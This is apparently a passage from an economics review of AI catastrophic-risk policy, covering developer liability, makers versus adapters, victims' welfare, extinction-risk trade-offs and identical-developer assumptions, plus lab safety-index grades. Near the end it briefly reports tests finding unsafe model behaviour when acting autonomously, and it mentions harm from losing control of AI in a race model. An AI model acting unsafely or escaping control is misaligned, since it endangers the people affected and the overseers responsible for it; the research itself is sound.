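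One reply, given in the bill's findings, is that reasonable care can't eliminate the danger and that a few companies profit from it. Another is that negligence can allow a release whose expected harm exceeds its value. Suppose a developer takes the $100 million precaution, which leaves $2 billion in expected harm, and releasing the model is worth $1 billion. A planner would cancel the release. Strict liability would lead the $800 billion developer to cancel it too, but negligence wouldn't, because the developer had already taken reasonable care.

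Strict liability wouldn't stop the $5 billion developer, which would expect to pay only $25 million. The bill doesn't require insurance, and the right to collect from any contributor helps victims only if a richer developer also worked on the model. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests a useful test for liability without fault, based on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. Large developers can probably reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it isn't clear that anyone can insure all of it. The bill would therefore work better alongside an insurance requirement or a safety rule.

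### Dividing responsibility between makers and adapters

Many companies build products on another company's model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The model bill deals with this by exempting most companies that adapt or use another developer's model, although they could still be liable under other laws.

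*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the reverse approach, regulating only the adapters, can make products less safe. In its model, a maker builds a general-purpose AI with some level of safety, and an adapter then makes it safer. In the simplest example, each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, and they share revenue equal to the final level of safety.

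Suppose the maker and the adapter split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the maker can contribute nothing, because the adapter will supply all the required safety as long as it still makes a profit. The adapter's profit falls to about 0.005 and the maker's rises to 0.245. The final safety level is 0.49, lower than the 0.5 reached without the rule.

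Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example, and one just above 0.375 cuts safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, some weak standard will backfire no matter how the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the maker has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the adapter a level of 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each gains from the safety the other adds, but without a rule neither can trust the other to add more. The model leaves out harm to bystanders, and this result depends on customers paying for all the extra safety.

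Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one maker and several competing adapters and finds that a minimum standard for the adapters' products never reduces total safety investment, though a very strict one could make adapters abandon the technology. Tsoy attributes the earlier finding that such standards can backfire to simplified costs and the lack of competition and bargaining over fees. A weak rule that covers only adapters may therefore backfire, and the risk is worth checking for, but these results don't justify expecting every such rule to fail.

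Tsoy also shows that if adapters already bear the cost of accidents, moving part of it to the maker changes neither safety investment nor profits. Suppose an adapter pays the maker a fee of $30 per unit and expects $10 in accident costs. If a new law holds the maker responsible for $6 of those costs, the maker raises its fee to $36, and the adapter still pays $40 in total.

Adding new liability gives the companies more to gain from preventing accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, so they produce less and have less reason to invest in safety. This investment rises if training can prevent most accidents, but can fall otherwise.

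Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show that the division of liability is unimportant for disasters. The result also depends on both companies being able to pay. Pommey (2026) studies two parties that might be judgment-proof and finds that it matters which one the regulator penalizes. In some cases, the best policy places the whole penalty on the party that hired the other.

Suppose, as before, that a $100 million precaution would halve a 1% chance of $400 billion in harm, and that a maker worth $800 billion supplies an adapter worth $5 billion. If only the adapter is liable, the precaution reduces the two companies' combined expected liability by $25 million, so neither has reason to pay for it. If the maker is liable for everything, the precaution reduces its expected liability by $2 billion. The maker would then take the precaution itself, or pay the adapter to take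 it if only the adapter could.

Making adapters liable is useful when they can prevent harm that makers can't. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh study harm from AI systems that produce false information. They find that making the companies that operate these systems liable can be worthwhile only if it leads the companies to monitor them. That may work for a chatbot that gives customers bad advice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, for the most severe harms, action by deployers or users would come too late or be too small, which favors making developers liable.

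The model bill would also cancel contracts that require an adapter to reimburse a developer for what it owes under the bill. This ban probably matters less for safety than it seems. When both companies can pay, they can adjust their fees to offset it, as in Tsoy's model. In a $400 billion disaster, an adapter worth $5 billion could reimburse only about 1% of the cost. The ban would mainly keep adapters from going bankrupt over a model they didn't build.

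## Victims' welfare: whose losses the model counts

Victims' welfare is the well-being of the people a disaster would harm, as represented in a model. Many models of AI developers have no figure for what victims would lose, although a court dividing the cost of a disaster starts from that figure. Economists handle victims' welfare in four ways: they leave it out, include it only because a disaster would hurt developers too, add it to a social planner's total, or let the victims act for themselves.

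Tsoy's model of a maker and its adapters leaves out victims' losses. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the model includes any damage to the agency's reputation and any penalty it pays, but not the customer's own loss. This is reasonable for a model that explains how much companies spend on preventing small accidents.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, harm matters only because every team gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster. Bova and colleagues note that this payoff could describe a disaster that society survives, if governments responded by banning the technology.

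Guerreiro and colleagues put the victims in the planner's total, which adds up the gains and losses of every household and the developer.

In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), victims can act for themselves, including through private spending on protection. Americans spent about $2 billion on guards, burglar alarms, lawyers and the like in 1965, while governments spent over $4 billion on police, courts and prisons. Becker notes that the private figure omits many precautions, such as taking taxis or living in the suburbs. Victims can also sue, or refuse consent where the law gives them that right.

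Victims' precautions make harm harder to measure. Suppose a new AI makes hacking easier, and a household that took no precautions would lose 5 to hackers. If the household spends 3 on security and then loses only 1, the AI has cost it 4, but a planner who counts only the damage from hacking will record 1.

### The developer's share of the harm

Guerreiro and colleagues use χ for the developer's own exposure to harm. A developer with χ = 0 is immune, and one with χ = 1 suffers as much as one household. χ differs from w, the weight a developer gives to other people's losses.

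Suppose there are 1,000 households, each user gets a net benefit of 10 from an AI, and each user adds an expected harm of h to every household. The developer charges 10, the most that users will pay. If every household buys the AI, the developer earns 10,000 and suffers an expected harm of 1,000h itself, so with χ = 1 it releases the AI as long as h is at most 10.

The planner counts the same harm 1,001 times, once for each household and once for the developer. It therefore releases the AI only if h is at most 10/1,001, or about 0.01. With N households, the developer's cutoff is the net benefit divided by χ, and the planner's is the net benefit divided by N + χ.

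| Expected harm per household from each user (h) | Developer, χ = 0 | Developer, χ = 1 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Release | Release | Release |
| 1 | Release | Release | Withhold |
| 20 | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

At the cutoff for the developer with χ = 1, every household loses 10,000 from a product worth 10 to it. Sharing the victims' fate therefore does very little to restrain a developer when there are many victims. With 100 million households, the planner's cutoff would be about 100 million times lower than the developer's.

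Developers may differ in exposure, for instance because one expects to be able to protect itself. These differences can greatly affect which AIs developers release, even though they barely change which ones they should release. If one developer has a χ of 0 and another has a χ of 2, a model that gave both the average of 1 would predict that neither releases an AI with h = 20, but the immune developer would release it. The planner's cutoff is almost the same for both developers, at 10/1,000 and 10/1,002.

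### Whose estimate of the harm?

The planner also needs an estimate of h, and Guerreiro and colleagues use the planner's own, as is common in this kind of work. In their model, households share the planner's beliefs, so the planner overrules only the developer's. This makes the approach less paternalistic than it sounds, but real households disagree with one another about AI.

In slides for *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) object that such work commonly assumes that a true belief exists and that the planner knows it. They ask which belief a planner should use when people disagree, and warn against overturning people's beliefs too freely. In the 2014 working paper, they propose a "belief-neutral" standard that avoids deciding who is right. An outcome counts as efficient only if it is efficient under every weighted average of people's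 beliefs, and as inefficient only if it is inefficient under all of them.

The standard works well for some races. Suppose two developers each spend 60 to compete for a prize of 100, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so each expects to gain 10. Only one can win, so together they spend 120 to get 100 and waste 20, whichever developer is right about its chances.

Disagreement about danger is harder to handle. If the developer in the earlier example thinks h is 0.001 and the public thinks it is 0.02, releasing the AI is worthwhile by the developer's estimate but harmful by the public's. The belief-neutral standard then can't be used to decide whether release is better, and Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rank every pair of outcomes. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the same problem for a planner who worries that everybody's beliefs may be wrong.

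A regulator can't wait for agreement on an estimate, because doing nothing leaves the decision to the developer. Using the regulator's estimate is therefore defensible, but an economist who does so should report how other estimates change the ranking of policies. A policy that ranks best under both the developer's beliefs and the public's has a much stronger case than one that ranks best only under the regulator's.

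### What a money total hides

In the example with h = 0.005, the planner approves the release. The developer earns 10,000 and suffers harm of 5, so it gains 9,995. Each household pays 10 for something worth 10 to it and also suffers harm of 5. The total gain is 4,995, although all 1,000 households are worse off.

Guerreiro and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the government can redistribute the gains as it likes. If it taxed the developer 7,500 and divided the money equally, each household would end up 2.5 better off. But the total would be the same without this transfer. In the model, a dollar is also worth the same to everyone, so a loss to a rich household lowers the total as much as an equal loss to a poor one.

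To add deaths to the total, a model has to assign them a dollar value. Economists usually base this value on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though this doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that amount.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

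In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live at about $10 million. That comes to $250,000 for each remaining year, or about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually. Jones uses this ratio to ask how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but adds a yearly risk of extinction, δ. Society should keep using the AI as long as δ × v is at most 10%, where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Today v is 6, so a 1% risk means an expected loss of 6% of consumption, and the AI is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

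As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case, with δ = 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, with the same δ, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

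The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. On the scale Jones uses for γ = 2, an average American's well-being is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth.

That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. In a second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

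| What AI provides if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the yearly death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model. With γ = 2, that benefit matters far more than the difference between 10% growth and unlimited wealth.

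These numbers are poor guides to how much risk to accept in practice. Jones says that his yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% are made up, and his model doesn't let society wait until AI is safer. A gamble with a 29% chance of extinction looks much worse if another decade of research could bring the same medical advances at a lower risk. The model is useful for showing how strongly the acceptable risk depends on γ and on longer lives, which a model that counts only developers' profits leaves out.

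### Rich, poor and unborn

People differ widely in their willingness to take risks, which the average American's willingness doesn't show. The table applies Jones's simplest model to three levels of consumption, with γ = 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%.

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life | Total risk the person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50,000 | 11% |
| $40,000 | $240,000 | 4% |
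| $80,000 | $1,040,000 | None |

Poorer people would accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth. But rich and poor face the same risk of extinction, so no level of risk suits everyone. A planner who valued life by each person's willingness to pay would count one lost year of the richest person's life as equal to about 21 of the poorest person's. A government can avoid this by using one value of life for everyone, though it still has to decide whether that value applies to people in poorer countries.

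People who haven't been born can't pay anything, so how much their losses count depends on the weight the planner gives to the future. More weight makes extinction worse, but it also makes longer lives more valuable. With unlimited consumption and γ = 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

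Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction for the sake of longer lives in the future. That risk is acceptable in the model because well-being is added up across everyone who might ever live, so a large enough gain for future people can outweigh the likely death of everyone alive now.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley raise a related objection to longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on a prominent longtermist argument, because it implies that humanity should reduce extinction risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

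Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a model that can leave future generations out. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade. It also assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety each year, or 29.5% if the model also gives weight to one future generation the size of today's population.

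Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, again ignoring future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, likewise concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

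Little of the danger falls on a developer. At the same prices, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $500 million to a company with 5,000 owners and staff, and $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. A company that feared only for its own people would therefore pay about one-70,000th as much for safety as the country as a whole would.

### Do a malicious developer's gains count?

A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would apparently have to count a terrorist's satisfaction. Becker includes such gains by defining the net damage from crime as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders, because he treats crime as one of many activities that harm other people.

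In the accident illustration, suppose a disaster does harm of 100, nobody pays compensation, and a malicious developer gets enjoyment worth 25 from the harm. Subtracting the enjoyment leaves a net harm of 75. The planner would then want the developer to spend 7.7 on precautions instead of 9, and would accept an 11.5% chance of disaster instead of 10%. If the developer's enjoyment were worth 100, the net harm would be zero and the planner would want no precautions.

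Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (reprinted in 1974), doubted that society puts any value on what people gain from murder, rape or arson. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as an arsonist whose fire warms the neighboring houses, but thought them too rare and too small to matter. Lewin and Trumbull (1990), in *The social value of crime?*, went further, arguing that calling an act criminal already implies that it has no social value, and that criminal law expresses a moral judgment as well as setting a price.

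*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) reviews this debate and defends counting the gains. Miceli points out that a person is an offender only if lawmakers have forbidden the act, and that lawmakers sometimes forbid the wrong acts, so people who break an unjust law in protest are offenders too. He also quotes David Friedman's 2000 argument that economists who ignore benefits to bad people are assuming their conclusions, because rules against those people then automatically look efficient.

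Steven Shavell, whom Miceli also quotes, draws the most useful distinction. Society gives little value to the enjoyment of someone else's suffering, but it is more willing to count other gains, such as a speeding driver's early arrival. A planner who followed this rule would ignore a malicious developer's pleasure in a disaster but count what a reckless developer's customers get from its product. This seems right for AI, and it answers much of Friedman's objection because the planner excludes a kind of gain, not a kind of person.

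A planner could also count only part of the malicious developer's enjoyment. McDonald (1987), in an article also called *Crime and Punishment*, adapts Becker's theory so that victims, offenders and other people can have different weights. With a weight of one-half on the developer's enjoyment, the net harm in the example would be 87.5.

Whether a model subtracts the perpetrators' satisfaction from the victims' losses makes little difference to the total in a large catastrophe. At $10 million per life, a million deaths count as a loss of $10 trillion. Even if a terrorist group's satisfaction were worth $1 billion, subtracting it would reduce the loss by only 0.01%.

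### When nobody survives to receive compensation

Extinction would leave no families to compensate, so the only possible compensation is money that people receive in advance for bearing the risk.

If a developer had to pay each person $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, it would owe Americans $34 trillion upfront, and it would also have to pay everyone else in the world. The price per person would probably rise faster than the risk. Someone who would accept $100,000 for a 1% chance of death might refuse any sum for a 50% chance, partly because they couldn't spend the money if they died.

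A fixed advance payment also does little for safety. A developer that has already paid for a 1% risk saves money by cutting precautions, unless somebody can measure the risk and raise the payment.

The planner's total still includes the loss from extinction, because it counts lost years of life even if no one can pay for them. But the usual defense of a money total, that the winners could compensate the losers, fails if everyone loses.

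Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people think the two are different and that this could justify accepting less risk. One reason to agree is that if only 10% died, the survivors could care for orphans, rebuild institutions and punish those responsible. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born.

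### People who never agreed to the risk

Households in Guerreiro and colleagues' model can choose not to buy an AI, but they can't avoid the harm from other people's use. The planner adds up users' benefits and bystanders' losses as if they all fell on one person. This is easiest to accept when every household is identical and uses the AI, as in their model after a full release. But during a limited test, people outside it suffer the harm without using the product.

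Even buyers may not have given meaningful consent. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who overlook harm to themselves, such as weaker memory from relying too much on a chatbot. Suppose the AI gives a user benefits worth 15 but also does 5 of such harm. A user who overlooked the harm would pay 15 instead of 10. The developer with χ = 1 would then release the AI for any h up to 15 instead of 10, while the planner's cutoff would still be about 0.01.

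Requiring consent would change who gets the gains. If h is 0.005 and households have the right to refuse, the developer can offer each of them 6 for permission. It pays 6,000 out of a gain of 9,995, and each household ends up 1 better off. A release that increases the total could in principle win everyone's agreement this way.

In practice, one household could hold out for most of the developer's gain, and nobody could negotiate with billions of people. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described an alternative in 1972, in which one party may go ahead without permission but must pay a price set by a court for the harm. This prevents holdouts, but victims can't refuse, and they get nothing if they die or if the developer can't pay.

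Defenders of the planner's approach can reply that people constantly impose risks on one another without consent. Drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission before using a street. A rule that required everyone's consent would stop most useful activities, which would harm people who hadn't consented to losing them. Miceli, following the economist Ronald Coase, stresses that harm is reciprocal, because protecting a farmer's crops from a rancher's cattle harms the rancher.

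The comparison with driving is convincing when risks are small and most people both drive and walk. It is weaker for a catastrophe that could kill people who benefit little from AI and cannot vote in the country that allows it. Democratic approval can partly replace individual consent, but only for a country's own voters.

### Predicting conduct and ranking policies

A model that omits victims' losses can still correctly predict what an indifferent developer will do, because that developer ignores those losses too. In the first example, a model that includes only the developer's revenue correctly predicts that an immune developer will release an AI with h = 1. An analyst who judged the release by that revenue alone would count a gain of 10,000, but including the harm to 1,000 households gives a net loss of 990,000.

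The same problem arises with more sophisticated policies. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. Losing to a rival then matters less, so developers take more care. In the running example of Armstrong and colleagues' race, the risk of disaster is 52% when all capabilities are public. The risk falls to 30% if both teams pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, but only to 36% if they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster.

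These may be good predictions, but they don't show which causes the clause should support. The teams might most value donations to their own foundations, while the public might gain more from causes that the teams like less. Choosing between them requires knowing how much more the public would gain and how much harm the additional six percentage points of risk would do, and the teams' payoffs include neither. If a disaster would cause $10 trillion in harm, the extra risk adds about $600 billion in expected harm, and the public's favored causes would have to do at least that much more good to justify it.

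If an analyst ranked policies only by the risk of disaster, an effective ban on AI would always come first, even if the danger were tiny and the technology would have cured cancer.

Ranking policies by developers' profits can be just as misleading. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of a government-backed slowdown in AI think it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Their model doesn't include customers or the public, so higher profits would look like an improvement whether they came from preventing a disaster or from overcharging customers.

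## When it is sound to assume identical developers

Economists have good reasons to start with identical developers, even though no two AI companies are alike. The equations are much easier to solve. When no team in Armstrong and colleagues' race knows any team's capability, a single condition gives every team's safety level. If each of five teams had its own enmity, an economist would have to solve five conditions together. An economist also has fewer numbers to guess. If five developers differ in five traits, the model needs 25 numbers, most of which nobody has measured, instead of the five it needs when the developers are identical.

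Assuming identical developers also makes it easier to see where a danger comes from. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two rivals that would suffer equally from a disaster both deploy too early because each expects the other to. Neither is malicious or foolish, so the danger can arise without a bad actor. If one had been reckless, a reader could have blamed the whole result on its recklessness.

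### Judging an assumption by its predictions

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions by comparing economic models to the formula for a falling object, which ignores air resistance. The formula is almost exactly right for a ball dropped from a roof and badly wrong for a feather, though both fall through the same air. Friedman concluded that economists should judge an assumption by whether it leads to predictions that are good enough for their purpose.

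One of his examples was the American cigarette industry. He thought an economist could predict how a cigarette tax would affect shop prices by treating the manufacturers as perfectly competitive makers of an identical product. The same assumption would have wrongly predicted their output during the Second World War, when the government controlled prices. Perfectly competitive firms would have cut production as their costs rose, but the cigarette companies raised it substantially, probably to protect their brands and market shares.

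Friedman's test is hard to apply to AI catastrophes because there is no record of them to compare with a model's predictions. Economists can check smaller predictions, such as whether a company shortens its safety tests when a rival catches up. Friedman accepted that a model's success on one question gives some confidence in its answer to another, and more when the questions are closely related. Shortening a safety test is only distantly related to causing a catastrophe, so predicting the first correctly gives little confidence in predictions of the second.

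### The case against a representative developer

A representative agent is one imagined decision-maker whose choices stand in for a whole group's. The idea goes back to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who, according to Hartley (1996, *Retrospectives*), invented a representative firm to describe the supply from an industry whose firms differed. Critics drove the concept out of economics for a time by arguing that it ignored important differences. Hartley thinks their criticisms also apply to its modern successors.

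Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, recommends "a decent burial" for the idea, for four reasons:

- A group of people who each choose sensibly need not behave like one sensible person.
- A policy may affect some members and not others. A rule that limits buying shares with borrowed money, for example, changes the behavior of only some investors, so a representative investor from before the rule is a poor guide to what happens after it.
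- The representative may prefer what everyone it represents rejects. In a 1984 example by the economist Michael Jerison, two people's combined purchases match those of one imaginary consumer, who prefers situation A to situation B. Both real people prefer B.
- When a prediction fails, an economist can't tell whether the theory of behavior was wrong or whether one agent was a bad stand-in for many.

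Identical-developer models partly escape this criticism because they contain several players, who can race against each other. Kirman still objects to games in which all players are the same, because such games avoid the question of what happens when people with conflicting interests meet. This objection is only partly right for AI, since identical developers do have conflicting interests because each wants to win. But the models leave out disagreement about how much danger is acceptable, which causes many of the problems with actual developers.

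Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, work out exactly when one person's well-being can stand for a group's. Suppose person i receives an amount xᵢ of something and has a trait aᵢ, such as a taste for risk. The group's average well-being equals that of one person with the average amount only if everyone's well-being has the form

c·x + h(a).

Each extra unit must add the same amount, c, for everybody, and the trait can only add or subtract a fixed amount. Most formulas economists use fail this condition, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has a lot of money.

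Jackson and Yariv's condition is strict because it requires an exact match, but an approximate match is often enough. In the accident illustration, a developer's chance of causing a disaster is 1 divided by the square root of its stake. Two developers with stakes of 20 and 100 have an average risk of 16.2%, while a developer with the average stake of 60 has a risk of 12.9%. If the stakes are 55 and 65, both figures round to 12.9%. Treating developers as identical causes little error when their differences are small and behavior changes smoothly.

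### When an average does no damage

Replacing developers with their average gives the right total under these conditions:

- The outcome changes in proportion to the trait, whoever has it. In the five-developer example, the average risk of 4.8% is also the total risk if only the winner can cause a disaster and all five are equally likely to win.
- No developer crosses a threshold that the others don't. This fails in the two-developer liability example, where a developer with the average assets would take the precaution but the one with $5 billion doesn't.
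- No extreme developer sets the total. Under weakest-link risk, the same five developers have a total risk of 20%, not 4.8%.
- The policy doesn't change who competes. In Polborn's model, a merger between a cautious developer and an eager one can raise the risk or nearly remove it, depending on whose priorities survive.

Treating developers as identical can also mislead when their traits are correlated. If more careless developers are more likely to win, averaging risk and the chance of winning separately understates the total risk.

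When assuming identical developers with the average value gives the wrong risk, assuming a different shared value may still give the right one. Under weakest-link risk, an economist can often use the prize value of the most eager developer. But this can fail when a policy changes which developer is most eager. Suppose three developers in Polborn's model value winning at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, with α = 3. The risk is 6.1%, the same as if all three had a value of 0.1. If a regulator lowers the most eager developer's value to 0.01, the identical-developer model, which lowers all three values to 0.01, predicts that the risk will fall to 0.7%. It falls only to 3.2%, because the developer with a value of 0.05 is now the most eager and determines the total risk.

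Assuming identical developers also makes a policy's effect look more abrupt than it is. Suppose each of five developers will abandon a dangerous project if the fine is high enough. If the necessary fine is 100 for all of them, a fine of 99 stops nobody and a fine of 100 stops everybody. If the necessary fines are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, the average is still 100, but a fine of 99 stops two developers and a fine of 100 stops three. Kirman credits the French economist Cournot with observing that such jumps can add up to a smooth total when people are different enough. That works for a million shoppers, but with five developers the total still changes in large steps.

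### Possibility, size and policy

Economists use models to show that something can happen, to predict how large it will be, and to choose a policy. Assuming that developers are identical is safest for the first purpose, because one consistent example is enough to show that something can happen. A model of a race between identical developers can prove that good intentions don't guarantee safety, but not that such a race is likely or that a malicious developer wouldn't make it worse.

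Even then, the result should still hold when developers differ slightly. Tan's finding that the size of the disaster doesn't matter fails this test, because it holds only when developers think they are exactly as dangerous as their rivals. In the earlier example with a disaster costing 3,000, a developer that puts its rival's risk at 50% loses its reason to move first if it puts its own risk at just 51.3%. For a disaster costing 300, the threshold is 60%. The larger the disaster, the closer developers have to think their risks are, so the result is most fragile for the extreme disasters that make it interesting.

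Other assumptions can matter more than the assumption that developers are identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon both have two identical players. In the 2025 model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from losing control of AI is greater than the advantage of going first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes its different result to timing, because players in the 2025 model choose before a race begins, while its own players are already racing. Adding differences among developers wouldn't settle which starting point is more realistic.

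Predicting the size of a risk requires the conditions for averaging to hold, at least roughly. An economist who knows only the average can still report a range. If five developers have an average risk of 4.8%, their total under weakest-link risk could be from 4.8%, if they are all alike, to 24%, if one developer poses all the risk. With independent risks, the range is only 21.8% to 24%, so finding out which developer is dangerous would add little to the estimate.

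The assumption of identical developers needs the most careful check when a model is used to choose a policy. Such a model only has to rank the options correctly, which it can do even if every number in it is wrong. But a model can also describe current conduct perfectly and still rank policies wrongly, as happens with a tax on realized harm when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Some policy questions can't even be posed in an identical-developer model. For example, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same preferences, so the model can't be used to decide whether a government should restrain the more eager firm.

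### A one-developer test

An economist can check the assumption with a simple procedure:

1. Solve the model with identical developers and rank the policies.
2. Change one trait of one developer by a plausible amount.
3. Solve the model again for all the developers, since the others may respond.
4. See whether the ranking has changed, and repeat the process for other traits.

In this example, five developers from the accident illustration can each do harm of 100, are indifferent to their victims and can pay exactly 100. The regulator can make developers compensate victims in full, require them to spend at least 6 on precautions (the most it can verify), or do both. The table shows the average cost of precautions and expected harm per developer, where lower is better.

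| Change to one developer | Liability | Rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| Cares fully about victims | 19.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Can do (and pay for) four times the harm | 23.0 | 28.9 | 23.0 |
| Sees half of the danger | 19.2 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| Sees a tenth of the danger | 22.0 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Can pay only 10 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 19.3 |

With identical developers, liability works better than the rule, and adding the rule to liability brings no further benefit, so an economist would advise against adding it if enforcement cost anything. But if one developer can pay only 10, the rule works better than liability, and using both works better still. If we instead assumed that all five developers could pay the average of 82, the cost under liability would be 19.1, and liability would still appear to work better than the rule.

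It also helps to find the smallest change that reverses the ranking. Here, the rule becomes better than liability when one developer can pay less than about 21. The regulator can then investigate whether any developer has that little money compared with the harm it could do.

Changing one trait at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Liability looks better when a developer can do four times the harm, as long as the developer can pay for it. If it can pay only 10, the cost is higher under liability (40.9) than under the rule (28.9). Economists should therefore also change pairs of traits that are likely to occur together. They should take extra care with models that have several equilibria, since the ranking might change only because the second solution describes a different equilibrium.

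An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a macroeconomic model of households that differed, then tried to explain its total employment, spending and wages as the choices of a single household. That household needed very odd preferences, such as tastes that kept changing, and economists often get the same result from actual American data. A similar warning sign for AI would be an "average developer" that seemed to fear disaster one year and ignore it the next. A change in which companies were leading would explain this more naturally.

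### How much real developers differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table includes three of the index's six areas. "Existential safety" is about preparing for AI that could threaten humanity.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
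|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

The average score is 1.27, which is close to Meta's score but far from the highest and lowest. But the grades differ least in existential safety, the area closest to catastrophic harm. A model with nine equally unprepared developers may therefore be less wrong about catastrophes than the overall scores suggest. This is uncertain because six companies received an F, the lowest possible grade, which could hide differences among them.

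The order also changes quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. An economist who assigned each company a permanent level of care would still be making a doubtful assumption.

The index measures practices and policies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The experts who gave the grades relied on public material and a company survey, so a careful but secretive company could get a low grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI laws, although the experts were independent of it.

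Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring danger. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act autonomously. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Such tests can reveal unsafe behavior that a company's documents omit, but they can't show whether the company was careless, short of money or mistaken.

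A company's published safety framework explains how it will manage the risks of more capable models, and so shows what it is prepared to promise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Whether a company has a framework is a crude measure. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI among the companies with fuller frameworks, but finds that xAI's procedures don't link a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework, and the institute thinks their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

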